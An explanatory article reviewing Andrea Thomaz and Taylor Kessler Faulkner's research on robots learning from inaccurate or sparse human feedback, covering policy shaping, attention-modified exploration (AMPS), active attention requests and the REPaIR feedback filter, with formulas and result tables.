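# Andrea Thomaz and Taylor Kessler Faulkner on robots that learn from inaccurate or sparse human feedback

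## Feedback as evidence about the right action

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or program by trial and error. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. This is slow, and a physical robot can break things while it explores. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person or sensor also gives feedback on the learner's actions, often just "good" or "bad". This feedback can prevent a lot of useless exploration if it is available and mostly correct.

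Andrea Thomaz and Taylor Kessler Faulkner have worked on what a robot should do when those two conditions fail. Thomaz, whose MIT doctoral thesis was *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), later worked with the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab at the University of Texas at Austin and co-founded Diligent Robotics, which makes hospital robots. In a seminar abstract on Robohub's page *Andrea Thomaz* (2019), Thomaz said the lab aims to break down assumptions about what data from an average human teacher looks like. Kessler Faulkner completed a doctorate with Thomaz in 2022. According to the biography on Talking Robotics' page *Taylor Kessler Faulkner*, Kessler Faulkner's goal is to create algorithms that let robots learn from people who may be inaccurate or inattentive. In the talk *Robots Learning from Real People*, Kessler Faulkner added that people often cannot give much input at all.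 Elaine Short, first at Austin and later at Tufts University, co-wrote several of the papers.

### States, rewards and exploration

A state describes the current situation. In the arcade game Pac-Man, played on a small grid, it consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the remaining food pellets. An action here is a step up, down, left or right, and a state-action pair is a state and one action available in it. The programmer writes a reward function, which in this game gives 500 points for eating all the food, 10 for each pellet, minus 1 for every time step and minus 500 if the ghost catches Pac-Man. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

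In Q-learning, the method under most of the work described here, the learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state-action pair. It estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. After each step the learner moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced. Early estimates are poor, so a learner that always took the action with the highest Q-value would settle too soon. Boltzmann exploration avoids this by giving every action some chance:

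P_Q(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ e^(Q(s,a′)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions a′ in the state. The constant τ is the temperature. A high τ makes the choice nearly random, and a low τ makes the learner almost always take the action that looks best.

### Reward or label

One way to use a teacher's "good" is to convert it into points and add them to the learner's reward, a technique called reward shaping. Programmers then have to decide how many points a "good" is worth, which the word itself doesn't indicate. The way people give feedback causes further problems. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, set out to test whether rewards from people are compatible with the kind of reward signal that the algorithms are designed for. Reviewing research of this sort, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, noted that people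 give more praise than criticism and stop praising once the learner seems to have learned the task. When the praise stops, a learner that adds up points receives less reward for the same behaviour, as if that behaviour had become less valuable.

TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone (2009) presented in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, uses no programmed reward, so the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour. The learner fits a model that predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone expect an attentive trainer to have already considered long-term effects, so the learner does not add up future approval. The model does not change when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped watching.

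Policy shaping keeps the programmed reward and uses the teacher's feedback separately. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, with Thomaz as last author, treats "right" or "wrong" as a label on the action just taken. The label is evidence, possibly mistaken, about whether that action was the best one in that state, and it never enters the Q-values. Knox and Stone also call the trainer's signal in TAMER a direct label on recent behaviour, but TAMER turns the signal into a quantity to maximise and has no explicit term for the chance that the trainer is wrong. Bahrpeyma's review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separates methods that add to the reward, methods that replace it and methods that guide the learner without changing it. In that scheme, TAMER belongs with replacement and policy shaping with guidance.

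### From labels to a probability

Suppose a teacher has labelled one state-action pair u times "good" and v times "bad". Let C, the trust parameter, be the assumed probability that any single label is correct, and assume that errors are independent of one another. If the action really is good, the probability of this particular run of labels is C^u (1−C)^v, because each "good" is then correct and each "bad" is an error. If the action is not good, the roles swap and the probability is C^v (1−C)^u. Before any feedback arrives, both possibilities get probability one half. Bayes' rule then gives

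P(action good) = C^u (1−C)^v / (C^u (1−C)^v + C^v (1−C)^u)

Dividing top and bottom by C^v (1−C)^v leaves only the difference Δ = u − v, the feedback balance:

P(action good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, four "good" labels and one "bad" give Δ = 3, and the formula puts the probability that the action is right at 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 64/65, or about 98 percent. Forty "good" labels and thirty-seven "bad" would give the same answer, because Δ is again 3. Each extra "good" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1−C), which is 4 when C = 0.8 and 9 when C = 0.9. At C = 0.5 the factor is 1, so every action's probability stays at one half and feedback has no effect. Below 0.5 the teacher is wrong more often than right, so a "good" label counts against the action.

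The learner then multiplies this probability by its own and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(a) = P_Q(a) · P(a good) / Σ P_Q(a′) · P(a′ good)

Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources that are independent given the truth, but the result depends on how actions without feedback are treated. Suppose the Q-values give "left" 70 percent and "right" 30 percent, and only "right" has feedback, with Δ = 3. The unlabelled "left" keeps its one half, so "right" rises to just 46 percent, and more praise will barely raise it further until the Q-values change. If the teacher had instead criticised "left" down to Δ = −3, "right" would have risen to 93 percent. Griffith and colleagues avoid this imbalance by assuming that the teacher has a single best action in mind for each state, so that praise for one action is also evidence against the others. With this assumption, the same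 praise raises "right" to 96 percent. Cederborg and colleagues, and later Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, used the simpler formula.

One referee, in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Policy Shaping*, objected that Δ is a value, so the method still converts feedback into numbers. The reply was that Δ is used to estimate how likely an action is to be right and is never mixed with the learner's estimates of future reward. That seems a fair answer. C has a practical advantage over a bonus of 100 points because it has a meaning outside the algorithm, and one could measure it by checking a teacher's labels.

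### Simulated teachers, then people

Griffith and colleagues tested the method, which they called Advise, on Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid with one ghost and on Frogger, a road-crossing game, on a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. They simulated the human teacher with a program that used a hand-made list of the best action in every state. Simulating the teacher let them set how often feedback arrived and how often it was correct. The learner used a Bayesian form of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each estimate is.

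They compared policy shaping with reward shaping and with two methods that Knox and Stone had found to work best for combining feedback with reward. Action biasing adds a bonus for past approval when the learner chooses an action. Control sharing sometimes picks the action with the best feedback. The scores below show cumulative reward over 300 games relative to the same learner with no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible, so zero means the teacher made no difference. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first, then the Frogger score.

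| Feedback | Policy shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, always correct | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| Every action, 55% correct | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |
| 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

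Policy shaping clearly performs best when feedback is perfect. When feedback is barely better than a coin toss, it gains nothing but does no real harm, while control sharing does very badly in Pac-Man. The comparison somewhat favors policy shaping, because the experimenters set its C to the teacher's true accuracy but left the other methods at settings tuned on perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues answer that knowing the accuracy would not have helped anyone set the other methods' parameters, and they show that the best bonus for action biasing changes with the quality of the feedback. They also enlarged Frogger to a 6-by-6 grid with four cars without changing any settings. Policy shaping still helped, and the other three methods had almost no effect. In a shorter account of the same work, they claim only that policy shaping performs similarly to the best existing methods and is more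 robust to noise, which fits the last row of the table better.

In these games, at least, a wrong guess at C does less harm than one might expect. With a teacher who commented half the time and was right 80 percent of the time, setting C to 0.55 lost most of the benefit, but setting it to 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues still warn that trusting feedback too much can leave the learner with a worse policy when feedback is rare. A single mistaken "bad" then weighs heavily and may never be corrected.

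Cederborg and colleagues replaced the program with 26 volunteers from their campus. Each volunteer first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised giving feedback, then watched five-minute videos of games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after each move so the volunteers had time to judge it. They all judged the same moves, which the experimenters had played. The learner received the full set of labels before it started, with C fixed at 0.7. The experimenters then measured its average score across 1,000 games of learning.

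Without a teacher, the average was 426 on one board and 354 on the other. A simulated teacher raised it to 444 and 372, and the volunteers raised it to 462 and 413. The researchers had expected the volunteers to do worse than the program. They attribute the difference to the simulated teacher being based on one winning strategy and marking down every departure from it, including moves that also led to a win, whereas people approved of several good routes. The volunteers' advantage therefore reflects the simulated teacher's narrowness as much as human skill. The result is still useful evidence that ordinary people's labels suit the formula, though under easy conditions: a familiar game, a pause after every move and nothing else to attend to.

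Even so, the volunteers gave no feedback about 30 percent of the time, and the learner had to interpret their silence. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even with data from the 13 people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Telling the other 13 that silence would count as approval lowered the averages to 447 and 371, roughly the level of the simulated teacher. Treating silence as "good" may have helped because the moves in the videos were better than random, rather than because people mean silence as approval. Cederborg and colleagues found that labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad". If a robot is still making its first clumsy attempts, treating silence as "bad" might work better.

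### What the formula takes for granted

Both studies assume that the teacher is always present. Griffith and colleagues allow feedback to be rare, but it is equally likely after every action, so the learner is never left without a teacher and has no reason to behave differently when unwatched. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, identified this assumption as unrealistic for a robot in someone's home. Their algorithm, AMPS, changes how the robot explores depending on whether a person is watching.

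The formula also requires errors to be random and to occur at a known rate. The requirement of a known rate is easier to relax than that of randomness. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate C separately for each of several teachers during learning. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise corrupts some of the feedback. But a person who misunderstands one part of a task will make the same mistake there every time, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. With C = 0.8, three "bad" labels on a good action lower its probability to 1/65, even if all three come from a single misunderstanding. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz therefore dropped the single error rate in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, and their algorithm, REPaIR,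 evaluates feedback separately for each state-action pair.

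## Teachers who are not always watching

Under policy shaping, when the teacher is silent, the feedback balance stays the same and the robot keeps learning from reward. But a robot in a home will often hear nothing from its teacher, and what it should do next depends on why. The teacher may have left the room, or may be watching without commenting, as the Pac-Man volunteers sometimes did. The teacher may also still be there but have stopped teaching, perhaps because the robot seems to have learned the task. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (2019) that earlier methods interpreted missing feedback the same way whether the teacher was absent or watching.

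Attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) makes the robot behave differently in those two cases. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues define attention as a person watching the robot and keeping track of what it does, and they assume the robot always knows whether it has attention. In their example, a robot learning to put away dishes already has a reliable way to handle cups. If it tries faster ways while the kitchen is empty, it may leave broken glass everywhere. It would do better to use the reliable way when alone and experiment when someone can step in.

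### How AMPS chooses an action

For each state, the robot records which actions the teacher has seen it take there. It also records which actions the teacher has approved, meaning those with a positive feedback balance. It then chooses as follows:

1. If someone is watching, the robot picks with equal chance between two sets: the actions the teacher has not yet seen in this state, and the approved actions.
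2. If nobody is watching, it keeps to the approved actions.
3. If the set it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping over all the actions.

Within a set, the robot uses the policy-shaping probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a robot can push a cup north, south, east or west, or declare the job finished. Its Q-values are still equal, C is 0.9, and the teacher has called "north" good once and "south" bad once. Ordinary policy shaping gives "north" a 36 percent chance of being chosen, "south" 4 percent and each of the other three actions 20 percent. Under AMPS, a watched robot picks "north" half the time and splits the other half among the three actions the teacher hasn't seen. An unwatched robot always picks "north", even if another action later has a higher Q-value.

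The rule doesn't distinguish a teacher who is watching silently from one who has stopped teaching. If the teacher watches an action without commenting, the robot counts that action as seen but not approved, and repeats it only when falling back on ordinary policy shaping. If the teacher stays in the room but stops commenting, the robot keeps trying new actions without getting feedback on them.

### Pushing a cup across a table

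Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested AMPS on a simulated table divided into a 6-by-8 grid. The robot earned 100 points for getting a cup to a goal square on the table's edge, lost 125 if the cup fell off and lost 1 for any other push. They chose an edge square because a learner without a teacher tends to avoid squares next to a drop. A simulated teacher approved pushes towards the goal and criticised pushes away from it. It commented 90 percent of the time when attentive and never when inattentive.

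They measured learning speed by the area under the learning curve, which is the total reward over all training episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task. The figures below are averages over 100 runs of 100 episodes each.

| Teacher's attention | AMPS | Policy shaping | Gain from AMPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of ten episodes | 7,024 | 4,878 | 44% |
| Half of the time | 6,854 | 5,441 | 26% |
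| Throughout | 6,832 | 6,446 | 6% |

AMPS's advantage over policy shaping shrinks as the teacher pays more attention, because policy shaping improves and AMPS does not. AMPS scored slightly higher with twenty attended episodes than with a hundred, probably because a watched robot keeps using some of its moves to try new actions, which lowers its score. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues accept that policy shaping might match AMPS under constant attention if it explored more aggressively. The evidence for AMPS is therefore strongest when the teacher is away most of the time.

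They then ran the task on a real robot arm. Fourteen people took part, but the researchers excluded four because of robot or participant errors. Each person taught a robot that used either AMPS or policy shaping. The robot announced each push, made it and waited for a click on "Good" or "Bad". Participants gave feedback for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, came back for four and left the robot alone for one. The researchers fixed this schedule in advance, so the robot never had to sense whether anyone was watching.

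Over those twenty episodes AMPS averaged −127 points and policy shaping −181, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.787). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation up to episode 150. AMPS was about 14 percent ahead, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.085). Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe the AMPS average as consistently higher and note that the first unattended period was short. With ten people split between two algorithms, the study is too small to show which one works better. It supports the design of the simulation, because the participants' feedback closely matched the simulated teacher's rule.

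### Letting the robot ask

AMPS leaves the teacher to decide when to watch, and the teacher may choose badly. Someone who has watched the robot put away four cups may turn to the sink just before it tries its first plate. In Active AMPS, the robot calls the teacher over when two conditions hold:

- At least t actions have passed since its last request, so the teacher gets a break.
- No action in the current state has a feedback balance of δ or more.

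Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set δ to 1, so the robot asks only where no action has received more "good" than "bad". Their pseudocode reverses this condition and has the robot ask where an approved action already exists. However, their written explanation matches the rule described here, as does the robot's behaviour in their experiments, where requests gradually stop as approvals build up.

They assume that the teacher always comes when called. The robot then chooses actions as a watched AMPS robot would. Because it calls the teacher only in states with no approved actions, it tries an unseen action half the time and uses ordinary policy shaping the other half.

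They simulated a sorting task with four cups, two of each colour, and two boxes. The robot could place a cup, remove one or declare the cups sorted, which ended the episode. It lost 1 point per move and 10 for a wrong declaration, and earned 100 for a correct one. The simulated teacher was always right. The comparison included AMPS Interval, a variant in which the teacher watches every third action. The results are averages over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes.

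| Method | When the teacher watches | Area under the curve | Actions watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AMPS | When asked | 8,881 | 18.7 |
| AMPS Interval | Every third action | 8,000 | 184.7 |
| Policy shaping | Every third action | 6,987 | 203.1 |
| Q-learning | Never | 5,738 | 0 |

Active AMPS gained 11.0 percent over AMPS Interval with 89.9 percent fewer watched actions. The abstract gives these figures as a comparison with AMPS, but the simulation included only the fixed-interval variant. A longer test would have shown an even larger reduction in watched actions, because Active AMPS eventually stops requesting attention, while AMPS Interval requests it for as long as the robot runs. Active AMPS stops its requests in a given state after one net approval.

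Kessler Faulkner and colleagues attribute the extra reward to feedback arriving in more informative states, but it may also come from the robot trying new actions less often, since it explores most when watched. They did not test a robot that asked just as rarely but at random moments, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Twelve people with something else to do

In the human study, twelve people divided their time between teaching a robot to sort cups and copying lists of words by hand at another table. Everyone tried all three versions of AMPS, in varying order. With plain AMPS, people decided when to watch. With the other two versions, the robot called them over and then told them it would learn on its own.

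Participants copied an average of 136 words with Active AMPS, 120 with AMPS Interval and 77 with plain AMPS. They gave feedback on 3.0, 4.0 and 5.8 actions respectively. Compared with plain AMPS, Active AMPS let people copy 77.5 percent more words while giving 48.5 percent less feedback. AMPS Interval, which does not take into account what the robot has learned, achieved nearly three quarters of the same gain in words. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from relieving people of the decision about when to check on the robot. Choosing the right state increased the number of words copied by a further 13.4 percent.

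The study provides little evidence about learning. Each robot action took about a minute, so each version ran for only twelve actions. Every round started from the same 47 actions of earlier training. When the researchers continued learning in simulation from each participant's results, the three versions scored 762, 761 and 761. They attribute the lack of a difference to the short teaching time. Participants rated Active AMPS as slightly less annoying than the other two versions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

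This time the robot did detect people. Participants wore a red jacket, and before each action an overhead camera checked for red in front of the robot's table. The robot could sense that someone was standing there, but not whether they were watching.

### A robot in a public atrium

Short, Allevato and Thomaz (2019), in *SAIL*, tested how much feedback a robot gets from people who, unlike laboratory participants, haven't agreed to teach it. They put a robot in the atrium of a public building for six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, with no attendant or written instructions. It had a table, a touchscreen with "success" and "failure" buttons, and a spoken request for help. An observer sitting nearby recorded how many people were available, so this robot didn't sense attention by itself either.

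In SAIL, an expert demonstrates a task once, which in the experiments was putting a block in a bowl or pouring it out again. The robot generates variations of the movement, tests them in simulation and keeps the quarter that best combine a different movement with a similar result. It performs these variations and asks passers-by whether each step worked. It uses their answers to model what success and failure look like in its sensor data, including joint effort, sound and motion. SAIL uses no reward function and is not a form of policy shaping.

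Passers-by labelled 163 of 496 actions, or about one every two minutes. In two pilot sessions, most people left after one or two steps, well before the robot had finished a task. Short and colleagues therefore changed the program so that the robot immediately showed any visitor a step it needed a label for. The robot learned to tell success from failure faster when it chose the step whose outcome was most ambiguous under the sensor model than when it chose the step it had tried least.

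People also tended to stay until the robot failed at something, then leave. This conflicts with the assumption in the original policy-shaping experiments that feedback is equally likely after every action. If failures drive teachers away, the robot has the fewest people to learn from just after it fails.

The quality of the labels is less certain than their number. Passers-by gave 95 "success" and 68 "failure" labels, so 42 percent were failures. An expert in the laboratory gave 391 "success" and 21 "failure" labels, so only 5 percent were failures. The robot may have failed more often in the atrium, or the passers-by may have been stricter or less accurate. Their labels did match patterns in the sensor data, so they weren't pressing buttons at random. On average, the model gave a "success" sample a probability of 0.51 under its success pattern and 0.05 under its failure pattern. For "failure"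 samples, the figures were 0.01 and 0.59.

Such a clear separation in the sensor data means the labels were consistent, but the data would separate just as well if everyone had mistaken the same harmless movement for a failure. Short and colleagues report no independent check of the passers-by's labels. Attention may also affect accuracy. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, including Kessler Faulkner, note in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that a robot may receive conflicting feedback on similar actions depending on how attentive the person is.

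### Does it matter when the robot asks?

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, compared Active AMPS with two other systems that take feedback while the robot is learning. They concluded that performance depends less on the amount of human input than on when it comes in the learning process. A study by Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gives some reason for caution. They simulated an arm that learned to pick up a cube and requested help only when its progress stalled or reversed. It reached 100 percent success using 13.2 percent of its budget of requests. An arm that asked at random also reached 100 percent, using 12.6 percent, while one without help reached 61 percent. They attribute the tie to the simplicity of the task, in which help is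 useful at almost any point. Sorting four cups is also a small task, so random requests might have done well there too.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. Active AMPS bases its requests only on whether the robot lacks an approved action, and it assumes that a teacher will respond every time. The robot in the 2026 study also learns from records of earlier interventions to predict whether a person's help is likely to improve matters. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked images on a screen, and they could set waypoints when it got stuck. Compared with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stopped or made no progress, the learned policy cut alerts from 17.0 to 10.7 per session. The robot explored 14 percent more ground and participants reported a lower workload,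 though their trust in the robot did not change significantly. Only 63 percent of the learned policy's alerts led to an intervention followed by progress.

Some evidence also favors letting people give feedback unprompted. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort objects in a virtual workshop and rate whether a robot kept enough distance from others. One group could open the rating screen at any time, and the other saw it after every third crate. The prompted group gave 9.2 ratings per person, compared with 5.2 in the other group, with no credible difference in mental workload. But 93 percent of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78 percent of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered ratings were a much better guide to how safe people said they had felt.

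Coroiu and colleagues caution that the prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The prompts also came at fixed points, so the result is more relevant to AMPS Interval than to Active AMPS. Still, a robot that accepts feedback only when it asks will miss complaints about anything it doesn't ask about.

### One mistaken "good"

The simulated teachers used to test AMPS and Active AMPS never approved a wrong action, but real teachers will. The published rules imply that one such mistake could do lasting damage under Active AMPS, though Kessler Faulkner and colleagues did not test this.

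Suppose the robot puts a red cup in the correct box and then takes it out, and the teacher accidentally clicks "Good". Removing the cup now has a balance of 1 and is the only approved action in that state, so the robot stops asking for attention there. The next time it reaches the state alone, it removes the cup. If the only approved action in the resulting state is to put the cup back, the robot keeps replacing and removing it, losing a point with every move. The episode never ends because the robot never declares the cups sorted.

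The robot's Q-values would reflect the losses, but the robot could not leave the loop because each state has only one approved action. Ordinary policy shaping would recover quickly. With C = 0.9, a single "good" makes an action 1.8 times as likely as an unlabelled one with the same Q-value, and at the temperature used in the sorting task, a Q-value disadvantage of about 0.18 cancels that out. Plain AMPS would also repeat the mistake while unwatched, but a teacher who happened to look in could click "Bad" and remove the approval. Under Active AMPS, the robot would never make a request in either state of the loop, so the teacher would have to check on it without being asked.

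A mistaken "bad" is much less harmful than a mistaken "good", because the state still has no approved action and the robot asks again on a later visit. A mistaken "good" may also be more common, since people tend to praise more than they criticise and the prompted ratings in the virtual workshop were overwhelmingly positive.

Raising δ to 2 would help. The robot would then need two net approvals before it stopped asking in a state, so it would make at least one extra request for each state it learns. If teachers wrongly approved a bad action 10 percent of the time and each error were independent, the chance of two wrong approvals in a row would be 1 percent. But if a teacher approved the same bad action twice because of the same misunderstanding, the robot would still stop asking.

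## Teachers who are wrong in particular situations

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues argue that the accuracy of feedback often depends on the state and the action. In their example, a teacher who doesn't know a robot arm's joint limits may approve the shortest path to an object even where the arm cannot bend that way, and criticise the detour that would work. The same teacher may always be right elsewhere on the table. Sensors have the same problem, as a camera may recognise objects reliably except when two of them are close together. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021), a short overview of the research at Austin, lists misunderstood tasks and short attention spans as the human limits that the algorithms address.

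Policy shaping handles random slips well, because later comments usually outweigh them. Suppose a teacher comments five times on a good action and clicks the wrong button one time in five. The feedback balance will be about 3 on average, enough to make policy shaping almost certain of the action when C = 0.8. The chance that all five comments are wrong is 1 in 3,125. But a teacher who misunderstands the situation will call the action "bad" all five times, and then Δ = −5:

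P(action good) = 0.8⁻⁵ / (0.8⁻⁵ + 0.2⁻⁵) = 1 / (1 + 4⁵) = 1/1025

Every further comment makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. The robot's Q-values could in principle still outweigh the feedback, but the robot learns an action's Q-value by taking the action, and it will now hardly ever take this one. A lower C only delays the problem. At C = 0.6, about seventeen wrong comments have the same effect as five at 0.8, and the robot also learns less from the teacher's correct feedback elsewhere.

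### Correct feedback and given feedback

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Besides the states, the actions and the reward function R, it specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how heavily to discount distant rewards. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues add two functions and call the result an Imperfect Feedback MDP. F*(s, a) is the correct feedback on an action and F(s, a) is the feedback the robot actually gets. A corruption function Γ, an idea they take from work by Everitt and colleagues on unreliable rewards, connects the two:

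F(s, a) = Γ(F*(s, a))

For a perfect teacher, Γ changes nothing. For the teacher who doesn't know the joint limits, Γ swaps "good" and "bad" near the limits and leaves all other feedback unchanged. Γ must then depend on the state and action as well as on the correct label, which the notation doesn't show.

F* is the feedback that would lead the robot to the best policy under R, so it ranks better actions above worse ones. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues assume that R is correct. Feedback is still useful because R is sparse, giving a large reward at the goal and small penalties elsewhere. R is easy to write, but the robot learns little from it before first reaching the goal, whereas F* would guide every step.

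The robot cannot observe Γ. It could work out which comments were correct once it had learned the true value of every action, but by then it would no longer need a teacher. REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) therefore estimates the corrections during learning. It filters feedback before the learning algorithm uses it, and it works with any algorithm that uses feedback without changing the reward function.

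### How REPaIR judges a comment

1. During an episode, the robot records each state, action and comment, and adds up its reward.
2. At the end, it compares the episode's total with the best total it has stored for each state-action pair it visited, and stores the higher of the two.
3. It scales each pair's best total to a number x between 0 and 1:

   x = (pair's best total − lowest stored best total) / (highest stored best total − lowest stored best total)

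Its trust in a "good" on that pair is x, and its trust in a "bad" is 1 − x. It keeps the comment if the trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

The robot uses episode totals because a good action in a sparse-reward task rarely earns anything immediately. Using the best total rather than the average keeps a good action from being rated poorly because of mistakes the robot made elsewhere in the episode. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reason that an action cannot be catastrophic if it has led to one of the higher totals.

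They tested the filter on a simulated task in which a robot has sixteen objects and must put four in one bin and two in another. It can add an object to either bin, remove one from either bin, or end the task. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for ending the task correctly and loses 10 for ending it wrongly. It can therefore earn at most 94, by making six placements and ending the task correctly. Suppose the lowest stored best total is −60, which the robot would get by making fifty moves and ending the task wrongly. A pair whose best total is 17 then has x = (17 + 60) / (94 + 60) = 77/154 = 0.5, so the robot's trust is 0.5 whether the comment was "good" or "bad".

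The learning algorithm behind the filter determines what happens to that comment. The experiments used policy shaping, control sharing (renamed TAMER-P) and action biasing (renamed TAMER-W). The last two are based on TAMER's predictions of approval. TAMER-P follows these predictions with probability p, and TAMER-W gives them weight w. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues gave each algorithm its own thresholds, which translate into the following episode totals when the lowest and highest totals are −60 and 94.

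| Algorithm (thresholds) | Keeps "good" | Reverses "good" | Keeps "bad" | Reverses "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping (0.05, 0.35) | −6 or more | −53 or less | 40 or less | 87 or more |
| TAMER-P (0.05, 0.85) | 71 or more | −53 or less | −37 or less | 87 or more |
| TAMER-W (0, 0.95) | 87 or more | −60 only | −53 or less | 94 only |

When the best total is 17, the policy shaping filter keeps either comment, while the TAMER-P and TAMER-W filters discard both. The TAMER-W filter discards most feedback and almost never reverses any.

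### When the filter reverses correct criticism

The formula can assign low trust to correct feedback, a weakness that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the first bin already holds its four objects. The robot adds a fifth, the teacher rightly says "bad", and the robot takes the object out again and finishes the task. The detour added two moves, so the episode's total is 92. For the move that added the fifth object, x is 152/154, and the trust in the teacher's "bad" is 2/154, or 0.013. That is below 0.05, so the filters for policy shaping and TAMER-P both turn the correct "bad" into a "good", and TAMER-W's filter discards it.

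Any total of 87 or more has this effect, so the robot could make three such detours in one episode and the filter would still reverse the criticism of all of them. The stored best total also never falls, so a wasteful move needs to appear in only one nearly perfect episode. The longer the robot trains, the more wasteful moves will have appeared in one.

Wrong praise can survive in the same way. In the bin task, every successful episode earns more than −6, so policy shaping's filter keeps a "good" on any move that has ever been part of a success. The filter would therefore keep a teacher's mistaken approval of taking a correctly sorted cup out of its box if the robot had once finished sorting after making that move.

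The filters can also reverse correct feedback early in learning. Until the robot first succeeds, the highest total it can score is −10, which it gets by ending the task as fast as possible with both bins empty. If that is its best total so far, its trust in a correct "bad" on ending the task is 0, and all three filters reverse the comment. The first success raises the robot's highest total, which raises that trust again. With totals running from −60 to 94, the trust would be about 0.68, and policy shaping's filter would keep the "bad".

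These calculations suggest that REPaIR is better suited to mistakes the robot cannot undo. Dropping a glass limits the total of every episode in which it happens, so the best total stored for that action stays low. Putting one object too many in a bin adds only two moves, so it barely lowers the best total.

### Simulated teachers with blind spots

To test REPaIR, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues built simulated teachers that were wrong in particular states. The teachers gave correct feedback in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of states, chosen at random. The researchers ran each combination of teacher and algorithm 30 times, for 100 episodes each time, and compared the areas under the learning curves.

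Each algorithm has a trust parameter: C for policy shaping, p for TAMER-P and w for TAMER-W. With REPaIR, they fixed it at 0.8 throughout. Without REPaIR, they tried ten settings between 0 and 1, because a programmer would not know in advance how good the teacher was. The cells below show how many of the ten settings REPaIR beat, how many showed no statistically significant difference, and how many beat REPaIR.

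| States with correct feedback | Policy shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 1 / 4 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 2 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 3 / 6 |

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report that REPaIR "matched or exceeded performance" in 83.33 percent of cases for each TAMER variant and 100 percent for policy shaping. The 83.33 percent means five of the six levels of correctness. A level counts if REPaIR either beat the algorithm or showed no significant difference from it for more than half of the ten settings. This standard is generous, since TAMER-P with REPaIR passes at 60 and 80 percent correct despite beating none of the settings and losing to four.

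Both TAMER variants fail the standard when the feedback is perfect. TAMER-P did better without REPaIR at five of the ten settings, and TAMER-W did better without it at six. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that a robot can take full advantage of perfect feedback if it trusts that feedback completely. The filter also tends to discard or reverse correct comments, which probably contributes.

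REPaIR's advantage is clearest when 40 percent of states receive correct feedback. In that condition, it beat all ten settings of policy shaping, all ten of TAMER-W, and eight of TAMER-P. A filter that evaluates each state-action pair separately should help most here, because no single value of C suits a teacher who is reliably right in some states and reliably wrong in many others.

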